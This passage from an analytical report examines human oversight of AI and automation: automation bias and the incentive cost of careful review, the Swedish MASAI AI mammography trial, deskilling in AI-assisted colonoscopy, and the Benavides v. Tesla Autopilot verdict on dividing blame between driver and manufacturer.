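The decision to keep him therefore depends on how well he handles the two worst errors in 1,000 payments, and the experiments provide little evidence about errors this rare. In a session of 30 cases, only about one participant in 17 would encounter one. Researchers would need about 15,000 cases to observe 30 such errors. A company could instead test reviewers on a set of serious past errors, but people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do in their normal work.

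### Automation bias and wandering attention

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice, as the clerk may have done when he refused the rent. It can also lead someone to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a nurse doesn't check a patient while the monitor is silent.

The effect can be large. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on keeping people able to take over from AI, cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers gave correct ratings in 79.7% of cases, but only 19.8% when given an AI suggestion. The drop presumably comes from cases where the suggestion was wrong, so it measures how easily people can be misled and doesn't show that AI made them worse overall. These readers had a low c in the formula. The fact-checkers, by contrast, rejected good advice. A company can't assume it knows which of these mistakes its reviewers will tend to make,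 and training them to be more skeptical could raise both c and f.

Attention is a separate problem. A clerk who reviews 200 payments a day sees about ten errors a day if the filter is right 95% of the time, but only one every five working days if it is right 99.9% of the time. With the more accurate filter, he has little reason to expect an error in the next payment, and he gets less practice at recognizing errors.

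Agarwal and colleagues found that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. Much of this is sensible, since the AI was usually right when it was confident. The researchers estimate that seeing the AI's assessments in their experiment made people's own information only slightly less accurate overall, though the effect was larger, at 2.7 points, on statements the AI rated as probably false. But the AI was wrong on more than a quarter of all statements, so participants still had good reason to stay alert.

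In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Those who had a high-quality AI became careless, missed some excellent applicants and made worse decisions than those who had a weaker AI or none, according to a book by Ethan Mollick that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*. Agarwal and colleagues report that more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's study, far more than the 9% to 11% they found when they compared people who saw the AI's estimate with people who did not.

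### The cost of motivating careful review

A reviewer who could find an AI's errors may still decide that looking for them isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI makes fewer errors, an employer has to pay more to keep people checking it carefully.

Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and careful review catches a share q of its errors. The review costs the worker effort that he values at k dollars per case. If the employer pays a bonus R for every correct result, careful review raises the worker's chance of a bonus by pq. He will bother only if

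R ≥ k ÷ (pq)

If the effort of careful review is worth 50 cents and it catches 80% of errors, the bonus for a correct result must be $12.50 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, $62.50 at 1%, and $625 at 0.1%. The employer has to pay this bonus on nearly every case, because nearly every result is correct whether or not anyone reviews it carefully.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that the cost grows without limit under any payment rule that depends only on the accuracy of the results, including random spot checks and bonuses for reaching a target. Under some of these rules, the cost might grow more slowly than in the example. Their proof assumes that workers care only about money and effort, and that the employer can reward them but not fine them. Many nurses and engineers also care about doing the job well, and a clerk may fear dismissal. In its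 summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, Wharton tells managers that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but the argument comes from economic theory, not from measuring how carefully people check AI at work.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors, by making the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of cases, and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of $12.50 is again enough to justify 50 cents of effort. The employer pays it only when the reviewer corrects a planted error, which happens in about 4% of cases, so the average cost stays at 50 cents per case however accurate the AI becomes.

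The bank would have to keep planted errors from reaching customers. It would also have to withhold pay for wrong overrides, because in a yes-or-no task the clerk could otherwise earn every bonus by reversing every decision. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's past mistakes, but a filter that changes every Sunday may no longer make them, so the clerk could be practicing on outdated faults. Even so, planted errors would give the bank a regular measure of c, which it can't easily get from ordinary payments.

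An employer can also make errors easier to predict. Wharton reports Cachon's view that people are most useful when they know which tasks an AI handles reliably and step in on the others. A radiologist who knows that a tool detects one disease well and another badly can concentrate on the second. Her knowledge stays accurate only if the tool doesn't change or somebody tells her what an update changed. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI's ability and therefore put their effort in the wrong place. In this model, a better AI does not necessarily produce better joint results.

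*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows in a theoretical model that an organization may deliberately invest less in an AI's reliability to get its people to make an effort. Bastani and Cachon reach a similar conclusion. This would be a strange choice for a hospital, which would have to accept more errors from its software in the hope that alert staff would catch enough of them. An employer could also let the AI decide alone and accept occasional failures. The division of cases in the fact-checking experiment does this when the AI's answers are confident.

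### Reviewing decisions and stopping a system

In most of these experiments, people and an AI system decided one case after another, and the researchers counted how many they got right. The system generally did not change during the experiment, and participants had no power to withdraw it. The results are therefore good evidence about the clerk who approves each payment, but much weaker evidence about the managers who can turn off the filter or the hospital committee that switched off Epic's sepsis alert.

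Stopping a system can matter far more than correcting individual decisions. Suppose the bank's filter classifies 1,000 payments a day and is normally right 95% of the time, until a faulty update cuts this to 60%. The filter then makes 350 extra errors a day. If somebody restores the old version after two days instead of 30, the bank avoids 9,800 of them. The clerk in the earlier example loses a net 8.5 correct decisions a day when the filter works well, so he would need more than three years to cause as many errors as the quick rollback prevents.

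This would justify keeping the clerk if his reviews were the only way to notice the fault. But a daily count of held payments might reveal it just as quickly, as a daily count of the sepsis alerts would have, and counting can't turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The bank could let the filter decide the payments on which it is reliably better than the clerk, provided somebody watches the counts and has the authority to restore an earlier version of the filter.

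The bank would still need people to examine some individual payments. A count doesn't show whether the filter's decisions are right, and nobody will notice when the filter becomes confidently wrong unless someone reviews the payments it is confident about. Staff could investigate a random sample of these each week without seeing the filter's score, which would keep automation bias out of the check. They would have more time for each payment than a clerk with 200 to clear, and the bank could use their findings to decide which payments the filter should still handle alone after the next update.

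## AI-supported cancer screening in hospitals

A Swedish trial on real patients has tested a division of work much like the one that did best in the fact-checking experiment. European breast cancer screening programs commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) in case one misses something. In the Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), an AI system chose which mammograms needed a second reader. The trial was more cautious than the experiment because a radiologist still read every mammogram, while the AI in the experiment decided some cases alone.

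### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19 of them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 52,872 women in the control group and 53,043 in the AI group. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas in the images.

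Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported in an interim analysis that this arrangement cut reading work by 44%. The rule explains nearly all of the reduction. If a tenth of examinations score 10, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final figures in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The number of cancers found at screening comes from an earlier analysis, which an expert panel summarizes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

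| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why fewer interval cancers did not prove superiority

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was less than 1.20 times the rate without it. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening narrowly met this criterion because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20.

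The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening to 18% more. They therefore do not show that it was better, which would have required the whole confidence interval to lie below 1. The two rates, 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of this size, researchers would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study was "not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

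The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment. Other women may have had cancers that grew too slowly ever to harm them, and detecting those would have raised the sensitivity figure without helping the women.

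The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, although Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive only. A second round of screening would help to settle whether the benefit is real, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women next time if the AI had mainly brought diagnoses forward. MASAI covered one round, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

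### What the radiologists contributed

MASAI is good evidence that a hospital can concentrate its radiologists' effort on the riskiest tenth of mammograms without an unacceptable loss. It can't show whether the radiologists made the AI more or less accurate, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. In terms of the override formula, nobody knows how many of Transpara's errors the radiologists corrected or how many of its correct assessments they rejected. Transpara also both sorted the mammograms and pointed out suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the benefits of the two.

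Norwegian screening records give some idea of how Transpara would do alone. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the version used in MASAI on 117,709 old examinations, each of which two radiologists had read without AI. The radiologists had found 737 cancers, and another 200 appeared within two years. Transpara gave its top score to 642 of the cancers the radiologists had found and 90 of those that appeared later. That makes 732 of the 937 cancers, almost as many as the radiologists had found.

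But the program also gave a score of 10 to 11,963 examinations, while the radiologists had called back only about 3,800 women for further tests. Recalling everyone with that score would have tripled the number of women sent for tests. A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more cancers. In MASAI, about a tenth of women must have scored 10 to account for the reduced workload, yet the interim analysis found that only 2.2% were recalled. The radiologists evidently dismissed most of the top scores without the rise in interval cancers that the trial was designed to rule out.

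The Norwegian data also suggest that radiologists and Transpara miss different cancers. Transpara gave a score of 10 to 90 cancers that screening by two radiologists had missed, and a lower score to 95 that the radiologists had found. The comparison is somewhat biased against the AI because nobody followed up its high scores at the time, so a cancer it spotted four years early would count as a false alarm.

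In other comparisons, whether AI outperforms radiologists depends on the setting. *ESR Essentials*, which contains recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports results from reader studies, in which radiologists read a set of test images. AI alone scored 0.87 in these studies and radiologists scored 0.81, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' past decisions in ordinary screening, the two performed about equally well.

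ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing AI as an independent reader. About 55,000 women each had their mammograms read by two radiologists and by an AI system whose results the radiologists could not see. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and the two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The AI still did not recall anyone by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that an examination with a high enough AI score went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither radiologist had selected it.

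How a program settles such disagreements can greatly affect the number of recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that results for designs with AI as an independent reader ranged from 20% fewer recalls to 90% more. Designs that used AI to sort examinations, as MASAI did, reduced recalls by 11% on average.

### Polish colonoscopies with the AI switched off

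Doctors who get used to AI may do worse when they work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

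In late 2021, the clinics began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a separate trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

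Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four clinics.

The result may still have little to do with lost skill. The clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have worked faster. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,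 considers this omission important and thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustment.

Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. If AI helps at all, the figure should have gone up. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become so much less attentive that the AI could not fully make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, though their study can't establish which is right. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already declined.

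Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have become used to the AI pointing things out and been less careful on AI-off days. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the work when a tool reliably takes over one part. Doctors could probably correct a habit like this faster than they could relearn a lost skill, but the difference doesn't help a patient examined on an AI-off day. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish team described its work as "hypothesis-generating".

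### A later test in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before.

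This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI completely in the last phase, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with it and days without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their confidence interval for the experienced doctors is also wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden a loss.

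Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced and the best doctors continued to improve. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study a reassuring signal. The study has the same weakness, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Overall, the evidence doesn't establish that AI makes doctors lose their skill, but a clinic would be unwise to assume that its own doctors are unaffected.

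### When the fallback is a doctor working alone

Michigan's hospital could switch off Epic's sepsis alert because its doctors could work without it. A clinic that plans to fall back on its doctors in the same way needs to know how well they work without AI now, which may differ from how well they worked before the clinic adopted it.

Suppose a faulty update lowers a clinic's adenoma detection rate with AI to 24%. Managers who remember a rate of 28.4% before AI would switch the system off. If the doctors' unaided rate has since fallen to 22.4%, switching to unaided screening would lower the rate further. Among 1,000 similar patients, a rate of 22.4% instead of 28.4% means 60 more people with undetected adenomas.

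van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the system off, either in routine work or in simulation. The measurement takes patience. By the formula used earlier for a device's error rate, a clinic would need about 330 examinations without AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in the second period, so a clinic could check its doctors as a group but would struggle to check any one of them. If AI does improve detection, patients examined on practice days also bear a cost, which is a good argument for using simulation where it is realistic enough.

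The fallback requires enough radiologists, as well as skilled ones. If a breast screening program adopts MASAI's arrangement and then has to switch the AI off, its radiologists will go from about 110 readings per 100 women back to 200, which is about 80% more work. A program that has used the savings to employ fewer radiologists could not do this without long delays. It would have to keep some staff in reserve, arrange help from other hospitals, or temporarily accept single reading without AI, which MASAI did not test.

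### Who was responsible for the reading

In MASAI, radiologists remained responsible for reading the mammograms, since at least one of them read every examination. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez likewise describes the AI as a support tool, not a substitute for the radiologist.

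The arrangement changes who is exposed to blame. For about nine women in ten, a normal result now depends on one radiologist's reading instead of two. If one of these women later develops cancer, her family can easily identify the radiologist who cleared her, but the screening program chose to remove the second reader and should have to justify that choice. An interval cancer is also weak evidence of a careless reading, since Larsen and colleagues cite research that classes only 20% to 30% of such cancers as ones radiologists could have detected earlier. To judge a particular case fairly, an investigator would also need to know which version of the AI program scored the image.

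### After a software update

The MASAI trial tested Transpara 1.7, but version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, thirteen months before the trial's final results appeared. Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on the Norwegian examinations. Version 2.1 performed better on average. It gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7.

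The average combines increases and decreases. The update raised the scores of 81 cancers to 10 but lowered the scores of 35 others from 10. Under MASAI's rule, those 35 would no longer have had a second reader. For 3, this might not have mattered, because both radiologists had judged the images clearly suspicious without any help. But 20 were interval cancers that both radiologists had read as normal, and for these a high score might have been the best chance of an early diagnosis.

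Repeating the trial for every version is unrealistic, because MASAI took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to the final results. A screening program could instead run the old and new versions on its own stored mammograms from women it has followed for at least two years. It would look closely at cancers that score below 10 and check whether that cutoff still sends about the same share of women to a second reader. A change control plan could set the pass mark for this test in advance.

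Stored images can't show how radiologists will respond to the new version. Larsen and colleagues note that more women scored 10 after the update and that its effect on recalls is unknown. Radiologists who have learned to dismiss most scores of 10 might dismiss the new ones too, including some that are right. The program would have to monitor recalls and detected cancers closely in the first months, then wait two years to count the interval cancers. At MASAI's rate, a hospital that screens 20,000 women would expect about 31 interval cancers. A 20% rise, the most the trial's design allowed, would add only six, too few for one hospital to distinguish from chance. Several programs using the same version would need to pool their results.

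## Benavides v. Tesla: dividing blame between driver and manufacturer

A driver supervising a car that steers itself may have only seconds to notice and correct a mistake, while a radiologist who doubts an AI score can look at the mammogram again. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a fatal crash between such a driver and Tesla, which made the car and its Autopilot system.

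### The crash on Card Sound Road

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides accepted. On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. The road ends at a T intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe just beyond the intersection. McGee dropped his phone, reached down for it, and drove through the intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Benavides and seriously injuring Angulo.

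Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. On a road like this one, the software limited the car to 45 mph. McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster, which suspended the limit, but the car kept steering itself. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator also turned off automatic emergency braking.

Engineers classify Autopilot as a Level 2 system, which means the car can steer and control its speed but the driver must watch the road throughout. Whenever a driver turned on Autosteer, Tesla displayed a message telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", but the software allowed McGee to use it on Card Sound Road.

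The car monitored the driver's attention by sensing hands on the wheel. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, it locked him out of Autosteer for the rest of the drive. Tesla called this lockout a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He had found he could often get Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

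### The arguments at trial

McGee never denied his own fault. He told the 911 operator that he had been looking down, and he later testified that he knew the car could not drive itself and that stopping at the sign was his job. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

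Angulo and Benavides's family agreed that McGee had been careless, but argued that Tesla had made his carelessness more likely and more dangerous. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, they faulted the car for lacking geofencing to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check whether the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

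The case for geofencing seems the strongest of the three. Tesla replied that of the more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing, and that the CT6 needed it because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. But in 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's software also already distinguished Card Sound Road from a highway and limited the speed there, so presumably it could have blocked Autosteer there too.

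Tesla argued that McGee was in control because he had his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. But he was feeling around for a phone at the time, which shows how little Tesla could detect by checking for hands on the wheel. A camera might have caught him looking down, but only four cars used one in 2019, so Tesla could fairly say that its method was normal for the industry.

The braking argument was weaker. The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, yet it neither warned McGee nor braked. Tesla explained that these detections came from a "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and can't control the car. Tesla had designed its emergency braking at the time to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Braking for objects beside the road would have caused more false alarms, and a car that stops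 suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. The plaintiffs never identified a 2019 car that could have stopped.

They also argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had claimed in a public video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Nobody showed that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's remarks, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. But he had probably watched online videos of Teslas, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel, and he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car.

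Asking people whether the car drives itself is a poor way to measure this kind of misunderstanding. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought it did. McGee would have correctly answered no and still expected the car to save him from a collision.

This affected how the District Court treated the warnings. Tesla argued that it did not have to warn anyone about driving without looking, because the danger is obvious. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which a reasonable driver might not find obvious after hearing Tesla's claims. She also noted that the on-screen messages gave instructions without mentioning the risk of injury or death. The manual, which Tesla provided on the car's touchscreen, did mention that risk, but McGee had not read it.

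The plaintiffs' hardest task was to prove that a different design would have prevented the crash. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. One expert, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that people using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often. Bloom let the jury decide because under Florida law an injury can have several causes, and the plaintiffs only had to show that Tesla's conduct was more likely than not a substantial one. Fortune (2025) reports that she dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial.

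### What Tesla has to pay

The jury returned its verdict on August 1, 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the damages can be calculated from the amounts the Expert Institute gives for each side of the case.

| Compensatory damages | Jury's total | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
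| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Both | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The other $86.43 million is McGee's share. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, so they presumably received whatever he agreed to pay.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of that sum. The 33% therefore reflects how the jury divided fault for the crash, but it is of little use for judging how Tesla's total damages compare with the harm.

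Tesla wants the punitive damages removed because it says Florida law allows them only for wrongdoing far worse than anything it did. It also argues that Florida law caps any punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would reduce them to about $128 million if the court starts from Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but would have no effect if the court starts from the full $129 million, because three times that is $387 million. Tesla further argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to no more than its compensatory share, and that the jury's $129 million should be at most $69 million. If Tesla lost on liability but won these last two arguments, it would owe about $46 million. It had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

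In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

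The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on November 9, 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that large verdicts will make manufacturers abandon new safety features, because any feature can embolden a reckless driver. This could happen if juries punished companies merely for offering driver assistance. But a company can also reduce its risk by keeping the feature and checking more carefully how people use it, as the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to do.

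### Was McGee a moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Elish developed the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones: Cautionary Tales in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) and named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. The term fits McGee only if he had little control over the crash, which depends on what he could have noticed and done, and how long he had.

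At 62 mph, a car travels about 91 feet per second. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds of driving. Suppose he needed 1.5 seconds to react and could then slow the car by 22.5 feet per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance he needed to stop was about

91 × 1.5 + 91² ÷ (2 × 22.5) ≈ 320 feet

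The first part is the distance the car covers before he brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. He could have looked up as late as 3.5 seconds before the crash and still stopped in time. For more than seven seconds before that, a glance at the road would have been enough.

The car gave McGee almost no help. Its last alert before the final seconds came about 66 seconds before the crash and warned only that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet from the point of impact. If McGee had seen that alert at once and reacted in 1.5 seconds, he would have had 0.15 seconds left to brake.

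McGee had the controls, a view of the road and enough time to avoid the crash, and he had chosen to drive 17 mph faster than Autopilot would have. He had also knowingly accepted a duty to supervise the machine, and someone who accepts that duty and then neglects it deserves blame for what follows. The jury had good reason to assign him most of the fault. If the alert had been his only chance to avoid the crash, he would instead have been a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

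But this argument doesn't clear Tesla. Autosteer kept the car in its lane while McGee looked for his phone. In an ordinary car he might have felt it drift and looked up, or he might not have dared to look down for so long. The experiments on reviewers also suggest that people pay less attention when a system rarely makes mistakes. Tesla had recorded McGee's own inattention 23 times, which was enough to foresee that he would break his promise to watch the road.

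Blaming Tesla also doesn't make McGee less blameworthy. A court has to divide damages into shares that add up to 100%, but moral blame has no fixed total. McGee's decision to reach for the phone would have been just as careless if Tesla's design had been perfect. Angulo and Benavides's family have the strongest claim to an explanation, because neither Angulo nor Benavides had agreed to supervise the car.

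### Uber's test car and the earlier Tesla trials

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car had a very different legal outcome. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed the woman in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over when necessary, but a television show was streaming on her phone.

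The NTSB found in 2019 that the car's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash but delayed its response by a second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless braking. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's system was driving.

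The board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and it rarely checked the recordings from its in-car cameras.

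Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Much like McGee, she had neglected her duty. But she was the only one to face criminal charges, although the NTSB had found serious failings at Uber, which set her working conditions. Her case fits Elish's description better than McGee's does, because McGee shared legal responsibility with Tesla.

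The comparison has limits. A prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while the plaintiffs in *Benavides* only had to show that their claims for compensation were more likely true than not. Uber also settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no jury divided the blame between the company and its employee.

Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports that Tesla had won two earlier trials in California by blaming the driver. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a third-party victim. A jury may find it easier to reject a claim from the driver's side of the crash than one from a bystander.

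Three trials with such different facts are too few to show how juries usually divide the blame, and more trials may not follow soon. Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Settlements compensate people sooner, but they keep evidence about the design from being tested in court.

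### Software updates and crash data

A carmaker that can change a car's software remotely keeps some control over the car after selling it. In December 2023, after a federal safety investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them new Autopilot software. The update added stronger warnings and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

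Cummings thought this remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been under suspension that day. The other expert, Alan Moore, suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts. McGee had so many strikeouts that a rule like this would have kept him off Autopilot for much of his three months with the car, and it might have persuaded him to pay attention. He could still have crashed while driving without Autopilot.

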